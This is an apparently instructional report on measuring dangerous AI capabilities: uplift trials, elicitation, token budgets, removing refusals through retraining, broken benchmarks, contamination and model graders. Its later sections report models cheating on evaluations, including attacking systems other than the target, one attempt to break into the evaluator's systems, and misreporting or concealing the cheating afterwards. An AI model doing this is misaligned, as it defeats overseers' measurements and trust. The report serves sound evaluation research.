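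Dropout can bias a trial even if its groups were well matched at the start. Suppose a chatbot keeps struggling participants going for eight weeks, while similar participants in the control group quit after two. Comparing only those who finished would compare the whole model group with the most capable members of the control group, making the model look less useful than it is. The standard remedy is to analyze everyone in the group they started in. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Excluding them would have made the cell-growing result statistically significant, so it matters that the researchers chose the main analysis in advance.

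Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A study with safeguards on measures the protected product, not the model alone. Zhang and colleagues left them on, though 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters off, but such models may still refuse requests, so a worst-case study should use a helpful-only model.

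### Cheaper substitutes

Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and testers need new participants to repeat one with a new model. Hong and colleagues published almost eight months after their trial began, and the models it started with were even older. Testing a model on a set of expert questions is much quicker, and testers can give every new model the same questions and compare the scores directly. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about practical laboratory problems, and the best model in the original study outscored 94% of expert virologists.

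But such a test leaves out the user. An expert writes a precise question and can tell when the answer is wrong, while a novice may not know what to ask or may follow bad advice for a week. The test also leaves out the internet group, so it can't show how much of the model's help people could have found online anyway.

Expert red-teaming captures some of the interaction between a person and a model. A specialist can spend days asking a model for help, following up on weak answers and trying several routes to the harm, whereas a trial can usually test only one. However, specialists may correct the model's mistakes without noticing and then credit it with their own knowledge. Without a control group, evaluators can't separate the model's contribution from the specialist's.

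A sensible compromise is to use question sets and red-teaming on every model, and occasionally run a human trial on tasks that these cheaper tests also cover. The trial would show how well scores on those tests predict what people can do. It needs a proper pilot first, since the pilot for the laboratory trial gave a badly wrong estimate of how hard the tasks were. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants, which could expose a broken task cheaply. The agents would be a poor guide to how many novices will finish, because they don't get stuck in the same places as people.

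## Getting a model to show what it can do

Question sets and red-teaming can replace human trials only if testers get the model to perform close to its best, and models rarely do so with default settings. Developers tune their products for ordinary customers, so a model may refuse a task, wait for approval, or explain how to do the task instead of doing it. It may also lack a tool it needs or hit a limit on how much text it can process. Any of these can lower the score of a model that could have done the task.

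*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model's performance by about as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation. That range covers many techniques, from better prompts to groups of models that criticise each other's work. The techniques differ greatly in the resources they require, and one that greatly raises scores on one kind of task may not help on another.

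### Prompts, scaffolds and reasoning effort

Rewording the prompt is the easiest change to make. Testers can clear up an ambiguous instruction, explain how the tools work, or tell the model to break the task into steps. This takes a few hours of work and some extra runs, and another model can do much of the rewording. How much it helps depends on the model, so comparing two models on identical prompts can understate what one of them can do. Testers can make the comparison fairer by giving each model the same number of rounds of prompt tuning.

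Testers can measure prompt sensitivity by trying several prompt wordings on the same tasks. If a model scores between 38% and 42% across five reasonable wordings, further rewording probably won't raise its score much. If its scores range from 20% to 45%, the result from any single wording is a poor guide to its ability.

Improving the scaffold takes more work because someone has to write and debug software. At a minimum, a model doing long tasks needs a way to run commands, see the results and keep track of its work when the record becomes too long to read at once. A common way to keep track is compaction, in which the model replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary.

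The gains from tools vary widely. When OpenAI researchers gave a model web access for security challenges, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Web access helped much more with biology questions. The researchers also tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best, but this added less than four percentage points on the security challenges.

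Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Changing it takes no engineering, but higher effort uses more tokens and makes each run slower and more expensive. The International Network says that more effort generally improves results, especially in advanced mathematics. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, accuracy reportedly peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per response. In a long task, a model that reasons at length about every step can also use up its token allowance before it finishes.

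### Larger token budgets

A token budget caps the total text a model can read and write during a run, including its reasoning. Testers set one to control costs. Until late 2025, the budget made little difference to security tests because most models got stuck well before they reached it.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the AI Security Institute in March 2026, reports that recent models now make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The institute and Irregular each ran some of their private security tasks. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, meaning steps in which the model acts and sees the result. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

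Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added three points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 13 points, but another 13 would require a budget of a billion tokens. Individual runs were still cheap. The institute's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

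The institute acknowledges that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. However, older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the models.

In a later article, *More compute, more capability* (2026), the institute found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the most capable models' estimated time horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer using the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and the speed of progress.

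This is probably because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. The institute estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for safety. For example, The Last Ones, the institute's simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

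Larger budgets don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside security. They compared each benchmark's usual budget with a larger one, let models submit more than one answer, and calculated what would happen if ten separate runs shared the budget of one long run. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's budget gain, which is in the benchmark's own points.

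| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated answers within a run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1 million to 10 million) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
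| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Larger token budgets brought only small gains in software, partly because testers already use large budgets for those benchmarks. When the institute measured from 1 million tokens instead, it found a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely rose even from a tiny starting budget, perhaps because the models had no good way to check their answers.

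To choose a budget, testers can plot the success rate against tokens used and see whether the curve flattens. If it is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound for that set-up. All ten models in the institute's security tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those results may be too low. The score may also be too low when the curve is flat, because a better scaffold might get the model past the point where it stalls.

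Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The institute recommends looking for the budget at which this cost is lowest. That helps in working out whether an attack would be worth the money, but it can hide some of a model's ability. Suppose 50 runs at $2 each produce one success, and 50 longer runs at $10 each produce four. The short runs cost less per success, at $100 against $125, but most people planning a serious attack would willingly pay the extra $25, and a tester who stopped at the short runs would report a success rate of 2% instead of 8%.

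### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its pass@100 is about 87%.

This calculation fails when the tries aren't independent, for instance because the model makes the same mistake every time. It also fails when 2% is an average across very different tasks. A model that always breaks into two of 100 networks and never into the others will still have broken into only 2% of them after 100 tries at each. Testers should run each task several times and look at the results task by task before they extrapolate.

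To account for related tries, the OpenAI researchers who tested web access replaced k in the formula with k raised to a power, α. If p is 2% and α is 0.5, 100 tries count as only ten independent ones, and the chance of success falls from 87% to 18%. They fitted this formula to results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of them. They call the estimate naive, and it may well be too low, because the formula assumes that enough tries would solve every challenge.

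An attacker can use repeated tries only if failures have few consequences and successes are easy to recognise. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can run a model hundreds of times and check whether each attack works. The first few failures against a live company network may set off an alarm. A person with 100 different protocols for growing a virus could need months in a laboratory to find the right one.

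Results from McFadyen and colleagues show the benefit of being able to recognise success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates the gain for a user who doesn't know which answer to trust, because it counts a run as successful if any of its answers was correct.

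Splitting a token budget across several short runs also leaves fewer tokens for each run. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run at the same total cost, probably because each short run ended too soon. Testers should therefore report the number of tries, the budget for each, and the success rate for a single try, which is the relevant rate for an attacker who gets only one chance.

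### Removing refusals and training for the task

Testing a helpful-only model raises the score only to the extent that refusals were lowering it. Making one takes some extra training, which is easy for the developer but often impossible for an outside tester without special access. Training the model on the dangerous task itself goes further, but requires suitable examples, specialist staff and possibly a lot of computing power.

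The best-documented public attempt to do both is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download the model's weights, and OpenAI can't recall them or stop people from training the model further, so it needed to know what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the attacker's role before the release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

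Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For computer security, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

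The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But the retrained model fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the training had targeted that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, so the released model probably already contained much of the knowledge.

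The security training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a good approach too early. These results are for a mid-2025 model, and newer models are much better at long tasks.

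OpenAI concluded that the retrained model was less capable overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI used this conclusion as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training data were limited and the scaffolds were simple, so the study may still have underestimated the model.

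METR, a research group that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR (2025) lists 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table shows eight. The review led to changes, including the training on faulty protocols and a graph of how results changed with more computation.

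METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent recommendations but only partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High. This was a serious omission because o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in protocols, so the case that o3 and the retrained gpt-oss were below the threshold seemed to depend heavily on it. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasons for them. METR's review therefore supports how OpenAI drew out the model's abilities much more than the conclusion OpenAI reached from the scores.

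### Tuning without inflating the score

Each of these changes gives testers another chance to overestimate the model. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and every prompt gives the model a 40% chance on each task. The scores will still vary by chance, and the highest will typically be about 26 tasks solved. If the testers report that score, they will claim a success rate of about 52% for a model whose real rate is 40%. Adding hints that help only with those 50 tasks would inflate the score even more.

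Safety tests that overestimate capabilities can make comparisons between models misleading, because the size of the overestimate depends on how many things the testers tried. A model that got 20 rounds of tuning will look more dangerous than an equally able model that got two. If a new model is later tested with fewer rounds, its lower score could look like evidence that it is safer.

The International Network considers tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, testers should divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

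- **Exploratory set:** 2 to 5 tasks for trying things out by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts, tools and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the tasks, which testers leave untouched until they have fixed the set-up and then use for the reported score.

With 100 tasks, testers could use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final evaluation. They should be careful when dividing closely related tasks among these sets. If the same flaw appears in a tuning task and an evaluation task, a prompt that mentions the flaw will raise the final score without making the model better at finding new flaws.

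Testers should log every change they make during tuning, including those they later drop, along with their reason for making it and its effect on the score. An entry might record that they told the model how many tokens it had left, that its score rose from 31 to 36 of 72 tasks, and that they kept the change. Readers can then see how hard the testers tried, which matters because a low score is better evidence of a real limit after twenty failed attempts to improve it than after one.

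The percentages are a rule of thumb. An evaluation set of 24 tasks gives an imprecise score, and the International Network notes that someone with thousands of tasks doesn't need to spend 70% of them on tuning. Once testers have changed the prompt in response to the final score, they can't reuse the evaluation set, because it has become part of the tuning set. They need new tasks.

### Deciding which failures count

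Even after careful tuning, some failures in the final run will have little to do with the model's ability. The practice of sorting them goes back to METR (2024), whose guidelines for capability elicitation separate "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, from "spurious" ones that testers can easily fix, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. The guidelines recommend leaving real failures in the score but correcting for spurious ones, even those that first appear in the final run.

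METR added an intermediate category, trade-offs, for problems that are easy to fix on one task but where the fix may cause trouble on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could lead to careless mistakes on other tasks. Testers can either correct these failures everywhere or try to fix them during tuning and accept whatever remains.

Testers can correct a spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, helping the model past the obstacle, or counting the run as a success. The choice can change the conclusion. In the water-company example, the model captured 6 of 40 flags against a threshold of 20. Suppose 8 of the 34 failures were refusals or software crashes, and another 5 were trade-offs. Counting all 13 as successes would raise the score to 19, just below the threshold. But if the testers fixed the problems behind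 the 8 refusals and crashes and reran those tasks, the model might capture only 3 more flags, for a total of 9. Rerunning takes longer but is usually fairer, because a model that crashed at the first step might well have failed at a later one.

Testers can easily be too generous here, since almost any mistake looks fixable once someone knows the answer. If a tester tells the model which computer to attack next, the tester is partly responsible for the success. Under METR's guidelines, a spurious failure should be noticeable to an attentive person without specialist knowledge, it should recur in much the same form, and its fix should work for nearly all tasks. Telling the model today's date meets these criteria, but giving it a hint about one particular network doesn't.

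METR also lists some warning signs. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones suggests that the testers fitted the set-up too closely to the tuning tasks. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score drops sharply after testers exclude or rerun some tasks, they may be gaming the result, because correcting spurious failures should raise the score.

These guidelines were informed guesses. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them or confirmed that failures fall into the groups it described. In its overview of the same resources, METR warned that misclassified failures could make the result too high or too low. A sensible report therefore gives the score before and after the corrections and lists the disputed cases.

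### Matching the effort to the attacker

Elicitation can set an upper limit on what attackers could achieve only if the testers are at least as good at it as the attackers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares the two sides' labour and skill. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

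The argument assumes that the model and the methods for using it stay the same. Over time, thousands of researchers and hobbyists will develop better scaffolds and training methods, and no team of contractors can match all of them. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. The contractors can read the same publications as the terrorists, so they should be able to keep up. The developer must also keep the model secure on its own servers, so that the developer can respond if a new test reveals a dangerous ability.

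That answer doesn't work for a model like gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers were probably better at training models than almost any attacker in 2025, so their result was strong evidence about what attackers could do then, but weaker evidence about what they could do two years later, when OpenAI would have no way to withdraw the model. METR also points out a case the study didn't cover. A biology company might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which would give attackers the benefit of training they could never have afforded.

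Redwood Research separates this problem from the problem of limiting what a model might do on its own initiative. In the second case, testers also have to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

### Leaving room for later improvements

Developers need a safety margin because people will keep finding better ways to use a model after the test ends. Suppose a model captures 17 of the 40 flags, and new scaffolds have typically added four flags to a model's score within six months. If the developer won't test again for six months, it should expect a score of about 21 and act as though the model had already crossed the threshold of 20. The developer could go ahead with a model that scored 12, as long as it ran the next test on schedule.

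The margin is hard to estimate. METR tried to measure how much improvements after training raise scores, but it describes the resulting predictions as rough, and its tasks may have exaggerated the effect because they suited the best GPT-4 systems of the time. Past gains are also a poor guide when a new method suddenly raises scores. The AI Security Institute therefore treats outside developments, such as a new scaffold, as a reason to retest a model. A developer can schedule the next test and bring it forward if something changes.

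METR also recommends that testers state in their report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they consider their margin sufficient. Another team can later check these declarations by trying to beat the score, and the developer can check them by comparing its forecast with what users actually achieve. If the other team doubles the score in a week, the original margin was too small and the next one should be larger.

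Testers can also go too far by using methods that no plausible attacker could match. The amateur in the water-company example has no access to the model's weights and can't spend a million dollars on training. If specialists retrain the model and capture 30 flags, testers learn something about what a government could do with stolen weights, but very little about what the amateur could do. A developer that used the result to restrict ordinary accounts might take a useful tool away from security staff without preventing any attack the amateur could have carried out.

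The AI Security Institute's protocol suggests considering each attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Testers could report one score for an amateur with a paid account, another for a skilled group with $10,000 to spend, and a third for a government that has the model's weights. Developers could then base their protections against each group on its score. The higher scores also suggest what amateurs may be able to do later, because computation gets cheaper and specialists publish their methods. A scaffold that took experts three months to build may be free to download by the time the developer tests its next model.

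## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating

Even a well-elicited model can get a misleading score if the test is flawed. The score will be too low if a task has no solution or the grader rejects correct answers, and too high if the model has already seen the answers or finds a way to score without doing the task. Testers can't count on these errors cancelling out, because they affect different tasks and different models.

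### Tasks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after each problem had been checked by three software engineers, and AI companies have used it widely to report progress.

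By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the problems were to blame. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests required repairs to three.

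OpenAI picked these 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so faulty problems were bound to be overrepresented. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If all the others are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but withdrew this advice in July after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review by engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That may be too low, because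 neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair passes. Such faults inflate scores, so adding a few points to every model's result would not correct the benchmark. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, but its audit of SWE-bench Verified includes examples that anyone can compare with the public code.

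Similar faults appeared in τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether a model can handle requests from a simulated airline customer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks that the more capable models failed more often than the less capable ones. They had two language models examine the logs, then checked every task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed, some because the expected answer broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average chance that a model would solve a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, because models had almost never managed this on the flawed tasks. But deciding what counts as a flaw takes judgement. A team at Amazon that reviewed the same tasks agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50.

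### Failures caused by the set-up

A sound task can still give a wrong result if the software around it is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks. In another case, just installing missing software packages improved a model's performance on a security test by 10%.

The connection to the model can also be at fault. If a hosting service cuts off every reply after a few thousand tokens, a model may seem to give up halfway through its work, and testers who look only at the scores would blame the model.

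Refusals are easy to miss when a model doesn't state them openly. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Some models had called key steps too dangerous, while others had abandoned the task, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. Automatic scoring gives each of these a zero, the same score a model gets when it tries hard and fails.

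### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model has learned from a test's questions or answers during training. Public benchmarks are especially exposed because developers train models on text and code from the web. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, but the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes.

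To test for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. GPT-5 was given the official solution and had 15 turns to try different ways to get each model to recall it. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained. For the cases that looked most contaminated, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems.

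A result like this proves that a model has seen the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score. The model might have solved the problem anyway. A model that fails to recite the answer may still have learned from it. Testers can estimate the effect by writing new problems of the same kind and keeping them private. If a model solves 80% of the public problems but only 55% of the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation, but the new problems may also be harder, so the testers should have people attempt both sets.

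OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and canary strings. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that lets a developer find the test in its training data and remove it. Canary strings only work if developers do this filtering. Writing tests privately is safer, but it is more expensive and makes it harder for outsiders to spot faulty tasks.

A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. According to CAISI's *Background* on evaluation cheating, Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Answers may also be in the files supplied with a task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

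CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. For security tests, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In the plant example, a model could look up known weaknesses but not a published solution to the imitation network, since someone attacking the real plant would have no such solution to look up.

### When a language model does the grading

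A simple program can check whether a model found a flag, but not whether a three-page laboratory plan would work, so testers often use another language model as the grader. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes science questions with answers of 100 to 400 words and considers their grading largely automatable. It also scores longer tasks automatically, using guidance from experts.

The guidance is usually a rubric, which sets out what earns each score. Asking whether a plan is "good" leaves the standard up to the grader. A better rubric might ask whether the plan includes a way to check that the third step worked, and give one example of a plan that includes such a check and one of a plan that doesn't.

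In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), RAND compared several ways of grading essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. The best method, called "single rubric", reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. It did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Matching non-experts is a low standard for specialist biology, where they may not notice a fatal mistake. RAND concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

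Graders also have some known biases. They can give higher scores to longer answers, and sometimes to their own answers or those of similar models. When a grader compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Testers can check for this by swapping the order. To check for length bias, they can compare the grader's scores with human scores separately for long and short answers. A developer grading its own model can add a grader from another company and see whether the results change.

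Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the grader to explain its reasoning before it gives a score and to cite the relevant passage, because graders sometimes report things that aren't there. They also recommend repeating all the checks against human judgement whenever testers change the grading model. A grader that scores too generously, as Jin and colleagues' did, could put a harmless model over a capability threshold.

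### How often models cheat

Evaluators define cheating slightly differently. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman count as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. They found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of the American centre's past runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and they call these figures lower bounds.

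AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts as well as successes, so its figures aren't comparable with the American ones. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. It ran five models on flag-finding security tests and used a language model to search the records for cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much the monitor missed by using cheating that people had already identified.

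Every model tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, including 67 out of 475 runs for GPT-5.4:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common methods included searching online for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. Differences of a point or so between models could easily be due to chance.

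AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal. But it tested only five models from two companies, too few to rule out a link. An earlier study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more, and that some cheated in most cases. That study used deliberately impossible tasks, where cheating is the only way to score. The two results are compatible if capable models cheat mainly when they can't find an honest solution.

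Faulty tasks may encourage cheating. In one AISI case, a model working on an accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. Fixing faulty tasks may therefore remove some of the cheating.

Asking models whether they had cheated didn't reliably reveal it. They often failed to mention what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't claim that they all meant to deceive. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning about the action in 87% of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether something would be cheating and then did it anyway.

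### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

In June 2026, METR reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The result depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
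|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved the task honestly |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair guide to the missing ones |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | The model could have solved the task honestly |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives models no credit for it but can underestimate a capable model that took a shortcut simply because it was quicker. Counting the run as a success can overestimate ability, since a model that finds the answer in the test software may be unable to do the work.

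Discarding the runs in which models cheated avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. If models cheat more on tasks they find difficult, the remaining runs will make them look too capable. METR also lost all its data on several long tasks that would have been the most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if it counts as success. The model's honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the other four it would have solved without cheating, which no scoring rule can determine.

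If the testers have caught all the cheating, counting it as failure gives a lower limit for these ten attempts, and counting it as success gives an upper limit. If both limits fall on the same side of a capability threshold, the cheating doesn't change the decision. METR's range was far too wide for that. Its upper figure was also beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

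METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it isn't an independent measurement of the model's time horizon.

To get the missing measurement, testers have to close the loophole and run the task again. They may also need to rewrite the rules, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The American centre found its own rules had been unclear. For one security benchmark, it had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a weakness, even though it thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. The new rule allows models to inspect the source code but not to look up exploit code or detailed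 analyses of the weakness.

A test is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere, as Kirgis and colleagues reply to people who think a success should count however the model achieved it. An attacker wouldn't care whether a model followed the rules, but a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test software won't help anyone attack a power company. If the model succeeded by breaking into a well-defended computer, testers should record that as evidence of a different ability, even though it doesn't count towards the original score.

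### Reading the transcripts

All these problems are easier to find in a transcript, the step-by-step record of what a model read, wrote and did. For example, a transcript usually shows whether a model scored zero because it refused, because a tool was missing or because the task was too hard.

Long tests can produce far more text than people have time to read, so testers have to choose a sample. The guidance from Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, the American centre and METR, suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. Alongside a random selection, testers should include passes and failures, short and long runs, and tasks on which the model's results vary a lot. They should also look for signs of particular faults:

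- A success in very few steps may mean that the model found a shortcut.
- A run that ended near its token limit may have needed a larger budget.
- A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones may have hit a broken task or refused.

Rare but serious behaviour needs extra attention. If only 1% of runs involve an attack on the test software, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time.

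Testers can then search all the transcripts automatically with a scanner. The simplest scanners look for particular words. Dubois and colleagues tried searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals, but models refused in too many ways. They switched to a language model that sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and refusing throughout. At first, this scanner sometimes tried to continue the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified its instructions.

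Testers need to check a scanner's accuracy before relying on its counts. They have people label a set of transcripts, preferably without seeing the scanner's answers, and compare the labels with those answers. The set should include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, so that testers can see what it missed.

A scanner's precision is the share of the transcripts it flags that contain the behaviour, and its recall is the share of all transcripts with the behaviour that it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a scanner flags 40 runs, including 18 of the 20. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 45%. That would be good enough if people read every flagged run, but reporting the 40 flags as a cheating rate of 4% would double the true figure.

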